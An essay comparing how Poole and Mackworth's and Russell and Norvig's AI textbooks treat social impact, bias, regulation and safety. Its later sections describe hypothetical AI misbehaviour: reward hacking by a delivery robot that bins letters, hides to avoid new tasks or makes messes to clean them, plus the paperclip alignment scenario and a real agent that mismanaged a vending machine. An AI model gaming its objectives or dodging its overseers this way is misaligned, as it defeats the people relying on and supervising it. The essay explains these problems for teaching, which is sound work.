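# Social impact, safety and the future of AI in Poole and Mackworth's textbook, compared with Russell and Norvig's

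## The textbook and its two closing chapters

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is a university textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia. Cambridge University Press published the first edition in 2010, the second in 2017 and the third in 2023. Most of the book teaches technical methods such as search, planning and machine learning. The last two chapters cover the social impact of AI (chapter 18) and the state of the field and its future (chapter 19).

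The standard textbook in the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA), also closes with a chapter on ethics and a chapter on the future. Russell and Norvig share many of Poole and Mackworth's concerns, but the two pairs disagree about whether the main danger lies in the objectives that people give to machines or in the people who build and regulate them.

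Poole is a professor of computer science and a former chair of the Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and Mackworth is a professor emeritus. In the *Preface* to the third edition, they address advanced undergraduates and graduate students, mainly in computer science but also in subjects like philosophy and psychology. They assume no earlier study of logic or probability. They warn that they chose foundations over coverage, which leaves a gap between the book and current research. With the publisher's permission, Poole and Mackworth offer the whole text free on the book's website, under a licence that lets people share it unaltered and non-commercially.

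### Agents and the design space

Poole and Mackworth define an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of chapter 1, they apply this definition to everything from a thermostat to a company with several goals and competitors. Counting companies as agents matters because some of Poole and Mackworth's worries about AI are about companies.

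Their favourite example is a delivery robot, which they describe in *Prototypical Applications*. It has wheels and a gripper, and it carries coffee and parcels around a building of laboratories and offices. Its output is mostly motor commands, and it has four kinds of input: knowledge its designer supplies (such as a map), its past experience, what its cameras and other sensors currently detect, and its goals and preferences. Somebody has to supply the goals, and Poole and Mackworth point out early on that it is often unclear whose goals they should be.

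Poole and Mackworth classify agents using an agent design space with ten dimensions, each with two to four possible values.

| Dimension | Possible values | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | flat, modular, hierarchical | Plans its day at the top level, controls its wheels at the bottom |
| Planning horizon | none, finite, indefinite, infinite | A coffee run takes an unknown number of steps; keeping its balance never ends |
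| Representation | states, features, individuals and relations | Needs only a few states to balance, but must reason about people, parcels and rooms to set priorities |
| Computational limits | perfect or bounded rationality | Must dodge a person before it has found the ideal path |
| Learning | knowledge given or learned | Finds out how slippery a shiny floor is |
| Sensing uncertainty | fully or partially observable | Cannot tell who is behind a closed door |
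| Effect uncertainty | deterministic or stochastic | Its wheels may slip |
| Preference | goals or complex preferences | "Bring Chris coffee", or a ranking of urgent mail against coffee |
| Number of agents | single, adversarial, multiple | Competes with other robots for power outlets; children may try to trick it |
| Interactivity | offline or online reasoning | Plans the day in advance, but handles the corridor as it comes |

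The simplest robot has the easy value on almost every dimension. It knows exactly where it is and what its actions will do, it is alone in the building, and it has one goal to reach. Its problem is then just to find a path through a graph. A harder value on any dimension changes the problem, and Poole and Mackworth think that sensing uncertainty probably adds the most difficulty. A good representation can save work. For example, thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe 2³⁰ states, just over a billion.

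A boundedly rational agent has to decide how long to think before acting. Suppose Q(t) is the quality of the best plan it has found after thinking for time t, and each unit of waiting reduces the plan's value by c. The agent should act when Q(t) − ct is highest, which in the book's worked example is after about 2.5 units of time. An agent that thinks for more than 4.3 units there would have done better to act at once on its first guess. In practice, an agent rarely knows how much a little more thought would help.

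Preference is the dimension most relevant to danger. A goal can be something that must be true at the end (Sam has coffee) or something that must stay true throughout (nobody gets hurt). Complex preferences require trade-offs, which can go wrong even without a machine. Poole and Mackworth imagine a teacher who optimises for student evaluations by letting students take it easy and giving them good marks, at the expense of their learning. They also imagine a system that recommends medical treatment, where the patient, the doctor, the payer and society may all want something different. The teacher has picked a bad measure, but the medical system could have an excellent measure and still leave open whose interests it should serve.

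The first edition had only nine dimensions, which Poole and Mackworth listed in *Dimensions of Complexity*; interactivity was added later. Chapter 19 of the third edition returns to the dimensions and uses them to classify eleven kinds of agent model from the book. None of the eleven reasons about individuals and relations. Only one is hierarchical, and it does not plan. Poole and Mackworth want students to picture an agent that takes the hard value on nearly every dimension at once, and in 2023 they still regarded building one as a research question.

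### From one section to a whole chapter

The 2010 edition covers the social side of AI in one section of the last chapter. That section, *Social and Ethical Consequences*, is largely about robots and driverless cars. Poole and Mackworth hoped that driverless cars would cut the 1.2 million road deaths a year and let roads carry up to three times the traffic, but they noted that many people saw these cars as forerunners of robot tanks. They divided robot ethics into three questions: how people should behave when they design and deploy robots, how robots should decide what to do, and what ethical issues come up when people deal with robots.

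They started with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harm to humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They observed that Asimov's plots come mostly from the gap between what people intend a robot to do and what it does. The worry about objectives was therefore already present in his fiction.

The 2017 edition kept the title *Social and Ethical Consequences*, the cars, the three questions and Asimov. Poole and Mackworth now also connected AI safety with trust. A face-recognition network may pick up a bias from its training images, and nobody can detect that bias by reading the network's internal numbers. One remedy they mentioned was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for the results of its actions, while in the inverse kind it watches what someone does and infers what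 that person wants. A machine might learn and adopt its user's values in this way. This is one approach to what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals fit human values and human survival.

The same section also discussed companies and governments. Poole and Mackworth expected winner-take-all markets to make some regulation of companies necessary, and they expected the companies to influence their regulators, which economists call regulatory capture. They also described the singularity, the point at which computers no longer need people in order to create more powerful computers. Unusually, they reasoned that corporations might reach it first, and act without effective human oversight, because a corporation with computers is more intelligent than any one computer. By 2017, the book therefore contained both candidates for the main source of danger,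 a few paragraphs apart. It also had proposals for a universal basic income and perhaps a wealth tax, in case automation left many people without paid work.

In 2010 Poole and Mackworth wrote that autonomous agents "could take unanticipated actions beyond our control". By 2023, in the opening of *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, "could" had become "can". Their wording on consequences became less certain. They wrote that there "must be" substantial good and bad effects in 2010, "will be" in 2017 and "may be" in 2023. Such small changes can be mere copy-editing, so they are weak evidence of a change in view. The change in the passage on war is harder to attribute to style. In 2010 they wrote that the dangers of robotic warfare were, "luckily", still science fiction, but in 2017 they described automated warfare as becoming a reality that people had to confront.

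They also became more modest about their own profession. In the first edition, they wrote that AI researchers had a unique perspective and the skills to help with problems like poverty and global warming. Seven years later, they wrote that researchers "potentially" had some of those skills and would have to convince experts in other fields that AI was not snake oil.

The third edition turned the section into a full chapter and added a social impact section to every chapter. Some of these sections trace the effects of design decisions and data choices, and others describe applications that have helped or harmed people. Poole and Mackworth write in the preface that everyone who works on AI now needs to understand its possible effects on society.

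The examples also changed. Chapter 18 still opens with a quotation about self-driving cars, but the first case Poole and Mackworth discuss is social media, where platforms choose what to show people to keep them engaged and sell more advertising. They then turn to automated decisions about loans, insurance and job applicants. The typical AI system in the 2010 edition was a robot that might one day misbehave, whereas in the 2023 edition it is software that a company already runs and that may be doing exactly what the company wants. The opening also drops two sentences from the earlier editions, in which Poole and Mackworth admitted that they could only skim the surface and allowed that autonomous agents are in one sense just the next stage of technology.

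Chapter 18 covers the digital economy, work and automation, transport, sustainability, human-centred AI, values and bias, ethics, certification and regulation. Chapter 19, *Retrospect and Prospect*, covers AI applications in use at the time of writing, the agent design space, and the field's possible future, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms humans on a wide range of tasks.

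### Readers, reviewers and the rival textbook

Instructors use the third edition, though not always its closing chapters. At the University of Illinois, the schedule for a spring 2026 course on AI, *Lectures and Daily Quizzes* (2026), takes most of its optional readings from Poole and Mackworth. These include sections for a lecture on fairness and for one on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. The course ended with lectures on consciousness and the future of work, for which the instructors assigned other optional readings, although chapter 18 discusses work at some length. One course is weak evidence about others, but this one fits the third edition's idea that students should meet social questions alongside the techniques.

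Independent reviews are hard to find. In *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the first edition for the library magazine *Choice*, J. Y. Cheung (2010) described the book's aim as a solid and coherent foundation for the field. The notice appeared thirteen years before chapter 18 took its present form. The book's website carries seventeen endorsements of the third edition from well-known researchers. One of them, Ben Shneiderman, who writes on human-centred AI, praises the social impact material in particular. These endorsements are advertisements, however, and Poole and Mackworth thank seven of the endorsers in the preface for feedback on the new edition.

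AIMA has a much larger readership. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Norvig is a former research director at Google who now works at Stanford. Their book first came out in 1995, and more than 1,500 universities were using it by 2023. The fourth edition came out in 2020, with an international printing in 2021, and was still the current edition in mid-2026. Older editions stay in use for a long time. Md Alimoor Reza's syllabus for Drake University's spring 2026 AI course, *CS 143* (2026), lists the third edition, from 2009, as the textbook. Reza scheduled classes on search, games, reinforcement learning and probability, but none on ethics or social impact.

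The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook has 28 chapters, and the last two, "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI" and "The Future of AI", correspond to Poole and Mackworth's chapters 18 and 19. Russell and Norvig's first chapter also has a section on "Risks and Benefits of AI", and Poole and Mackworth's first chapter ends with a section on social impact, so a student who starts either book at the beginning reads about possible harms before learning any algorithms.

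## Poole and Mackworth on present harms, ethics and law

In chapter 18's section on bias, Poole and Mackworth argue that any AI system that makes decisions reflects somebody's values, and that the key question is whose. These are usually the values of the designer or owner, or values implicit in the training data. Poole and Mackworth then ask whether anyone can state those values openly, and whether they match the values of everyone the system affects.

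### Why ask "whose values?" first

There is good reason to put this question ahead of the technical ones. Poole and Mackworth point out in chapter 7 that a learned model's prediction does not determine what anyone should do. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 10% chance of defaulting on a loan, the bank still has to decide how much risk to accept and how much it minds turning away someone who would have repaid. Before that, somebody chose what the model should predict, which data to train it on and what would count as a good result, and making the model more accurate cannot correct a bad choice at that stage.

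The best evidence in the book is a case from health care, which Poole and Mackworth take from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). A model chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Health services had historically spent less on black patients, so the model recommended less care for them than for other patients with the same symptoms. Race was not an input, but it was correlated with some of the inputs. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Obermeyer's team worked with the designers to change what the model predicted, and the new models were much fairer.

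This case also exposes a weakness in the question "whose?" The designers may have had excellent values and no wish for black patients to get less care, but chosen a convenient yet poor measure. That looks more like a mistake about objectives than a conflict of interests. Poole and Mackworth could reply that the data reflected the values of the health system that produced it, but then the question no longer has a very definite answer.

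The social media feed at the start of *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* suits Poole and Mackworth's argument better, because the feed's owner gets the engagement and advertising revenue it wanted. They think maximising engagement often leads to hostility and polarisation, though they give no figures. Someone who blames badly chosen objectives can also use this example, since engagement is a poor measure of what is good for users, but a better measure only helps if the company has a reason to adopt it.

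The word "bias" causes confusion in these discussions because it has two meanings. In machine learning, it is a neutral term for a tendency to prefer one hypothesis over another. A program that is given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and predicts 8 has a bias towards simple patterns, since infinitely many other rules fit these numbers. Every effective learning algorithm needs some such bias, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner beats any other on unseen cases when you average over all possible patterns. In ordinary speech, bias means unfair prejudice for or against a person or group. A model can predict its data very well and still be biased in this second sense, as Poole and Mackworth suspect some models for policing and hiring were.

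People sometimes disagree about the right answers to train a model on, such as whether a post is toxic. A model that learns the majority's answer will ignore minorities, who are often most at risk. However, Poole and Mackworth quote Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), who argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law changed to allow it. For example, an auditor can rerun a hiring model with one detail of a CV changed, but it is hard to test a manager's decisions this way.

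Poole and Mackworth's sections on the wider economy are also largely about who benefits and who is harmed. In their section on the digital economy, they describe a winner-take-all dynamic in which powerful companies track users and grow more dominant, and they use Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for the mass harvesting of personal data. In their section on work, they find no consensus about mass unemployment and prefer to look at skills rather than whole jobs. Human judgement becomes relatively more valuable as machines take over prediction. Gig workers gain flexibility but lose sick leave and union bargaining. Most private vehicles are in use only about 5% of the time, so shared driverless ones could free land for housing and parks, but in their section on transport Poole and Mackworth call such ideas "mostly science fiction" for now. In *Sustainability*, they say that computing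 saves materials by replacing physical goods with data, but also uses a lot of energy and produces millions of tonnes of electronic waste a year, which does particular damage in the Global South.

### Ethics for people and ethics for machines

In *Ethics*, Poole and Mackworth separate morals, which guide an individual, from ethics, which apply to a community or profession. They describe three kinds of ethical code: virtue ethics is based on the character of the agent, consequentialist ethics on the outcomes of actions for everyone, and deontological ethics on rules. In one of the chapter's *Exercises*, students apply one of these to the design of a driverless car. A consequentialist car might break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital if the likely benefit outweighed the risk to other people, whereas a car with a strict rule about speed would not. Virtue ethics probably suits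 the engineers better than the car, since it is easier to say what honesty means for an engineer who discovers a fault late than for a car.

A code of ethics can apply to the people who design, sell and use AI, or to the AI systems themselves. Professional bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) already have codes for people. For machines, Poole and Mackworth start from Asimov's laws, but they warn that many proposals assume we can impose and verify safety requirements, which we cannot yet do. That is a reason to concentrate on the codes for people for now.

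Blame also depends on who counts as a moral agent, meaning someone who can tell right from wrong and is responsible for their actions. A moral patient is someone whom moral agents ought to treat well. An adult is normally both, a baby is only a moral patient, and a traditional car is neither. Poole and Mackworth presume that current AI systems are not moral patients, but they leave open whether future ones could be, and whether any AI system could ever be a moral agent. If a lending program is not a moral agent, people are responsible when it unfairly refuses a loan.

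### Facial identification

The longest example in the ethics section is facial recognition. Poole and Mackworth distinguish verification, which checks a face against one stored template (as when a phone unlocks), from identification, which looks for a face in a database. They think identification would cause harm even if it were perfect, because people who know that cameras always recognise them will avoid doing anything unusual, including criticising the authorities, even when they intend no wrong. When identification makes mistakes, the error rate is usually much higher for disadvantaged people.

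If a random stranger matches a given face with probability p, searching a database of N people will produce N × p false matches on average. Poole and Mackworth give p as 1 in 10 million for the iPhone, which is very good for a phone that few strangers pick up. At that rate, searching a database of all 8 billion people on Earth would produce about 800 false matches for a single face.

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives a weaker figure, a chance of less than 1 in 1,000,000 that a random person can unlock someone's phone. With that figure, the calculation gives up to 8,000 false matches. If there were 8,000 and the right person were also in the database, picking a match at random would find them about once in 8,000 attempts. Apple warns that the chance of a false match is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

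The correction strengthens Poole and Mackworth's argument that a system that works well for one phone can fail badly as a search tool. This can happen even if the database doesn't cover the whole world. At a false-match rate of 1 in a million, a police search of 5 million faces would produce about five false matches. Face ID also measures depth, and Poole and Mackworth note that systems using ordinary images have much higher error rates.

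### When people check the machine

A common safeguard is to have a person check what the machine recommends. Poole and Mackworth have doubts about this in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*. They say a driver with little to do may be distracted or asleep when the car needs help. They also rely on an experiment to argue that an explanation of a wrong answer may do more harm than good.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 84% of the reviews right, while unaided people in a pilot got 87% for beer and 85% for books. On the law questions, the AI got 65% and people got 67%. Some participants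 worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for law questions. Each condition had around 100 people, and bonuses gave participants a reason to beat the AI instead of copying it.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also got the basic explanation. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

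Poole and Mackworth quote the general conclusion that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it is correct, but they leave out an exception. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot. The findings about wrong advice rest on few items, since the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews and seven in the 20 law questions. Online workers assessing beer reviews may also behave differently from doctors or judges.

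Bansal and colleagues review an earlier study in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate alone and about 75% accurate with AI help. The AI was 87% accurate by itself, so having a person make the final decision lowered accuracy.

Governments nevertheless rely on human checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people seem unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because someone is supposedly checking them. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and get public approval before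 they start.

Human checks can still help. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI made partly different mistakes, so each could correct the other. This is harder for reviewers with many cases and tight schedules. Green told the *Financial Times* that some reviewers work under these conditions, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Even so, human review is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

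### Are ethical principles useless?

Poole and Mackworth end their ethics section with a dispute about whether written principles do any good. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that they do not, because words like "fairness" are vague enough to fit whatever a company already planned, the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and nobody is penalized for breaking a principle. For example, the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work could not veto projects.

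Munn's best evidence is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues. They told software engineering students and professional developers to consider the ACM's code of ethics and found no discernible difference from a control group. In separate interviews at five companies, every participant agreed that ethics was important but said that their AI development did not take it into account.

Poole and Mackworth also point readers to a reply by Lundgren (2023), who thinks guidelines for AI are immature rather than useless. The better ones require specific things of developers, such as choosing between competing values and telling users what they chose. Lundgren thinks some vagueness at the top level is unavoidable because sensible measures of fairness can conflict.

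For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 borrowers, with 50 future defaulters in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default. The model treats the groups alike by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would have repaid (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Unless the model predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate, tuning cannot equalise all three measures. Somebody has to choose which one matters, and a good guideline can require them to choose openly.

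Lundgren accepts that guidelines cannot be enforced by themselves, but notes that they can inform technical standards and then law. Munn's position is similar, as he also wants audits and regulation. Lundgren is more convincing on whether principles can be precise, but Munn is more convincing on whether they change what developers do, because he has behavioural evidence and Lundgren mostly has examples of well-written guidelines.

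### The case for regulation

Poole and Mackworth take a similar position in *Governance and Regulation*, where they call ethical codes "necessary but not sufficient". A company that sells advertising has little reason to restrain its own tracking, and one country can hardly restrain that tracking alone because the business is global. They cite the EU's 2016 data protection law as a partial success. Many companies welcomed uniform rules, and countries outside the EU passed similar laws, but surveillance capitalism continued.

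Poole and Mackworth mention two ways in which companies can weaken the law, ethics washing and regulatory capture. In ethics washing, a company adopts an internal code and then argues that this makes regulation unnecessary. They say only that corporations "are alleged" to do this, but they call capture "pervasive" without giving an example. If capture is pervasive, it is a problem for their own proposal, because captured regulators may write new rules that suit the companies. They suggest professional standards, product certification and independent oversight as further protection, but do not explain how to keep those bodies independent. The exercises ask students for three reasons for restricting AI and three against.

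### The laws since 2022

Poole and Mackworth described the law as it stood in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, so their account is now out of date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It still follows the principle they explained, that more dangerous uses face stricter rules.

Some details of the Act later changed. Poole and Mackworth wrote that it would ban social scoring by governments but allow it in the private sector. The European Commission now lists social scoring as a banned practice, with no exemption for the private sector. The ban covers selling these systems as well as using them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Credit scoring remains legal as a high-risk use. Poole and Mackworth also expected a ban on predictive policing, but the Commission's list covers only predictions about whether an individual will commit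 a crime, not forecasts of where crime will happen.

The largest addition is a set of rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that legislators added these rules late in the negotiations. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the models, demand changes and impose fines.

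The Act applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
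| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Automated decisions about loans and job applicants, which Poole and Mackworth mention on the first page of their chapter, will therefore not be subject to these rules until the end of 2027.

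The Act also fits autonomous agents poorly, and agents are the subject of Poole and Mackworth's book. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear limits and stable risks, and that responsibility is clearly divided among the companies involved. They describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not on the Commission's list of high-risk uses, even though an agent with the same faults could do far more damage elsewhere. Poole and Mackworth suggested in 2023 that their agent design space might give lawmakers a better technical basis, but the Act sorts systems mainly by their use.

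Poole and Mackworth expected the AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for harm, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant could show otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. A companion law on defective products passed in 2024. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* links the withdrawal to pressure from large technology companies, which would fit the worry about regulatory capture, but adds that the proposal's prospects in Europe had always been uncertain.

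For the United States, Poole and Mackworth pointed to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five principles for automated systems. According to its disclaimer, the document was non-binding and was not government policy. The White House removed the document from its website when the administration changed in January 2025, as *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reported.

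Federal policy then moved towards fewer restrictions. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to remove burdens on AI development and let federal law override state law, according to LexBlog's *Trump administration unveils new AI policy framework calling on Congress to act* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted stricter rules for AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, many of which drew on the Blueprint.

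## Poole and Mackworth on safety and the long term

Poole and Mackworth describe the worst case for unsafe models in a single six-sentence paragraph of *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*. The paragraph before it, about *Frankenstein*, has seven sentences.

### The alignment passage

Poole and Mackworth present the danger as other people's view. They write that some people believe AGI could improve itself until it became a superintelligence able to dominate humans, and they trace this idea to I. J. Good in 1965. They then describe a thought experiment, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, in which an AGI whose goal includes making as many paperclips as possible could use up every resource it can reach, including those that people need. They call the thought experiment "seemingly absurd" and say it "purports to show" that an apparently innocuous AGI "without common sense"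 could threaten humanity's existence if people gave it the wrong goals. They name this the alignment problem, then turn to another topic.

The word "purports" suggests that Poole and Mackworth don't fully endorse the claim. In their slides for *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, they omit the word and say that such an AGI could pose an existential threat. The difference may mean nothing, since slides leave little room for hedging.

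The phrase "without common sense" is more questionable, because it suggests that a more sensible paperclip machine would be safe. A machine can know what people want without having the same goals. One with excellent common sense would know that nobody wants the world turned into paperclips, but if its goal were still to make them, that knowledge would mainly help it predict who would try to stop it.

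Poole and Mackworth then turn to "a more immediate threat", which is that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons could decide who lives or dies without proper supervision. Unfair decisions about mortgages and jobs are a milder version of the same worry. These harms come sooner, but that doesn't determine which danger is larger.

Poole and Mackworth devote two sentences to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), calling it a proposed technique for incorporating human values and noting that a key module of ChatGPT uses it. They do not explain how it works. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the model for producing more of what they liked. In the slides, the question of whose values these should be comes just before the statement that RLHF learns human values from samples. The question is fair because the samples come from whoever does the judging. The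 judges may also miss things, a problem that Poole and Mackworth discuss five chapters earlier but do not connect to RLHF.

### Five ways a robot can go wrong

The more technical safety material is in section 13.10, *Social Impact*, at the end of the reinforcement learning chapter. Poole and Mackworth take its five problems from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which studies accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that may come from poor design.

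One problem is side effects. If a designer rewards a delivery robot only for speed, the fastest route may involve spilling coffee on the carpet or running over a cat. The designer could add a penalty for hitting cats, but there are too many possible accidents to list for every task. Some harm may also be unavoidable, because a robot that delivers outdoors will probably run over ants.

A seemingly simpler option is to penalise all change by subtracting an amount that grows with the distance d(s, s₀) between the building's current state s and its starting state s₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised this way would also resist changes that other people make, so it might try to stop anyone from moving a chair. It is better to compare the building with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops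 acting while it carries a heavy box is not being passive.

A scoring rule that looks sensible can lead to reward hacking. Suppose the delivery robot loses a point for each letter it has not delivered and one for each minute it works. If it takes an hour to deliver 20 letters, it loses 60 points. If it takes a minute to put them in the bin, it loses only one point, because no undelivered letters are left. Poole and Mackworth also imagine a robot that hides so that nobody can give it new tasks, and a cleaning robot that makes messes in order to clean them up. A better learning algorithm would not help, because it would find these tricks sooner.

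Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a robot that nobody wants to watch and correct all day. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot can only ask occasionally, so it has to work out the rest from a few answers.

A robot that learns by trial and error might also throw coffee at someone once to discover that this earns a negative reward. Safe exploration means letting it experiment only within limits that rule out such actions. Finally, the world a robot works in will differ from the one it trained in, which researchers call distributional shift. Cleaning habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

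Amodei and colleagues sort the five problems by cause, a grouping that Poole and Mackworth leave out. Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem even when the designer can recognise good behaviour, because checking it takes a lot of time and effort. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the objective is right. So this list by machine learning researchers attributes only some accidents to a wrong objective. It leaves out deliberate misuse of a working system because Amodei and colleagues chose to write only about accidents.

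They also said little about superintelligence, because they thought extreme scenarios could lead to vague speculation. Yet they expected the five problems to matter more as AI became more capable and took on more important work. Poole and Mackworth do not mention that expectation, so a student could easily miss that the paperclip machine in chapter 18 has the same fault as the coffee robot in chapter 13.

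### Asimov's laws and formal proof

Another approach is to give robots rules they may never break. In *Ethics*, Poole and Mackworth return to Asimov's three laws, which rank avoiding harm to people above obedience, and obedience above self-preservation. The first law also forbids a robot from letting someone come to harm through its own inaction.

Asimov's laws are harder to program than they look. Poole and Mackworth explain that he did not write them in a formal language, so a literal reading can differ from a sensible one. Taken literally, the first law would make a robot stop a surgeon from operating. The strict order of priority also causes trouble. Almost anything a delivery robot does carries a tiny risk of hurting someone, and because the first law always outranks the second, no request for coffee could justify that risk. The first law also forbids a robot from allowing harm through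 inaction, which is even harder to obey because someone is always in danger somewhere.

Poole and Mackworth have more hope for formal verification, proving that a system's behaviour will always satisfy a written specification, including safety constraints. A proof can cover every rare case, which testing cannot do. Chip makers already use formal verification. Intel took a $475 million charge in 1994 because of a division bug in its Pentium processors, and then invested heavily in verification. In one common method, engineers write a logical formula that can be true only if the design breaks a rule within a certain number of steps. If a program finds a way to make the formula true, it has found a bug. If it cannot, the engineers allow more steps and try again.

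A division circuit has an exact specification, but one for "do not hurt anyone in this corridor" is much harder to write. Proving that a system meets a bad specification is no more useful than getting a high score on a bad reward. Poole and Mackworth admit that nobody can yet verify that an AI system is safe. They also mention Bill Joy, who worried so much about controlling new technologies that in 2000 he called, unsuccessfully, for a moratorium on robotics, AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering.

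### Choosing a method for the job

Chapter 19 offers more practical advice. In *Deploying AI*, Poole and Mackworth give a decision tree for choosing a technology, and its first question is whether mistakes could have severe consequences. The table below follows the version in their accompanying slides (2023).

| Stakes | Data and knowledge | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | An assessment of what everyone affected stands to gain or lose, reliable components, and possibly a person in the loop |
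| Low | Plenty of uniform data, new cases like the training cases, unstructured (such as images or text) | Deep learning |
| Low | The same, but in tables of ordinary values | Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees |
| Low | The same, but in tables made up mostly of identifiers, such as student numbers | Relational models |
| Low | Plenty of uniform data, but new cases differ from the training cases | A causal model |
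| Low | Little data, but expert knowledge | A Bayesian model that starts from what experts believe |
| Low | Little data and no expert knowledge | A simple model |

Whether a program is low-stakes or high-stakes can depend on how people use it. A diagnostic system that reminds doctors of illnesses they may have forgotten could be low-stakes, but it becomes high-stakes if doctors rely on it.

A low error rate does not make a decision low-stakes either. Suppose a car has a 1 in 10 million chance each day of meeting an odd event, such as a mattress falling off the lorry in front. One driver would meet it about once every 27,000 years on average. The chance that at least one car in a fleet meets it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each car's daily chance and n is the number of cars times the number of days. For 5 million cars over a week, n is 35 million and the chance is about 97%.

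There are also many kinds of odd event. If there were 1,000 equally rare kinds, the fleet would encounter about 500 such events a day. Even if the cars handled 99.9% of them safely, they would mishandle about one every two days.

This reasoning undermines one of Poole and Mackworth's own examples. They list recommending videos as a low-stakes decision, but chapter 18 opens with the harm that social media companies do by choosing what to show people. One bad recommendation hardly matters, but a platform makes so many that their combined effect can be large, and the tree has no question about combined effects.

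### The forecasts in 2026

Poole and Mackworth open *Looking Ahead* with a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected its new computer to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. They then make several forecasts of their own. Some were safe, such as their correct forecast that generative AI would become more sophisticated.

A bolder claim is that an agent cannot learn to make decisions in the world from passive observation, such as text or video alone. Writers leave out the mundane details that everyone knows. A video does not specify what the agent in it did, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Observation can also mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show more deaths among people who took it, even if the drug works.

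*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a good test, a set of puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. If a strong human player needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)², with a cap for very fast solutions. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. In March 2026 the best of four leading models scored 0.5%, although all four had learned from enormous amounts of text.

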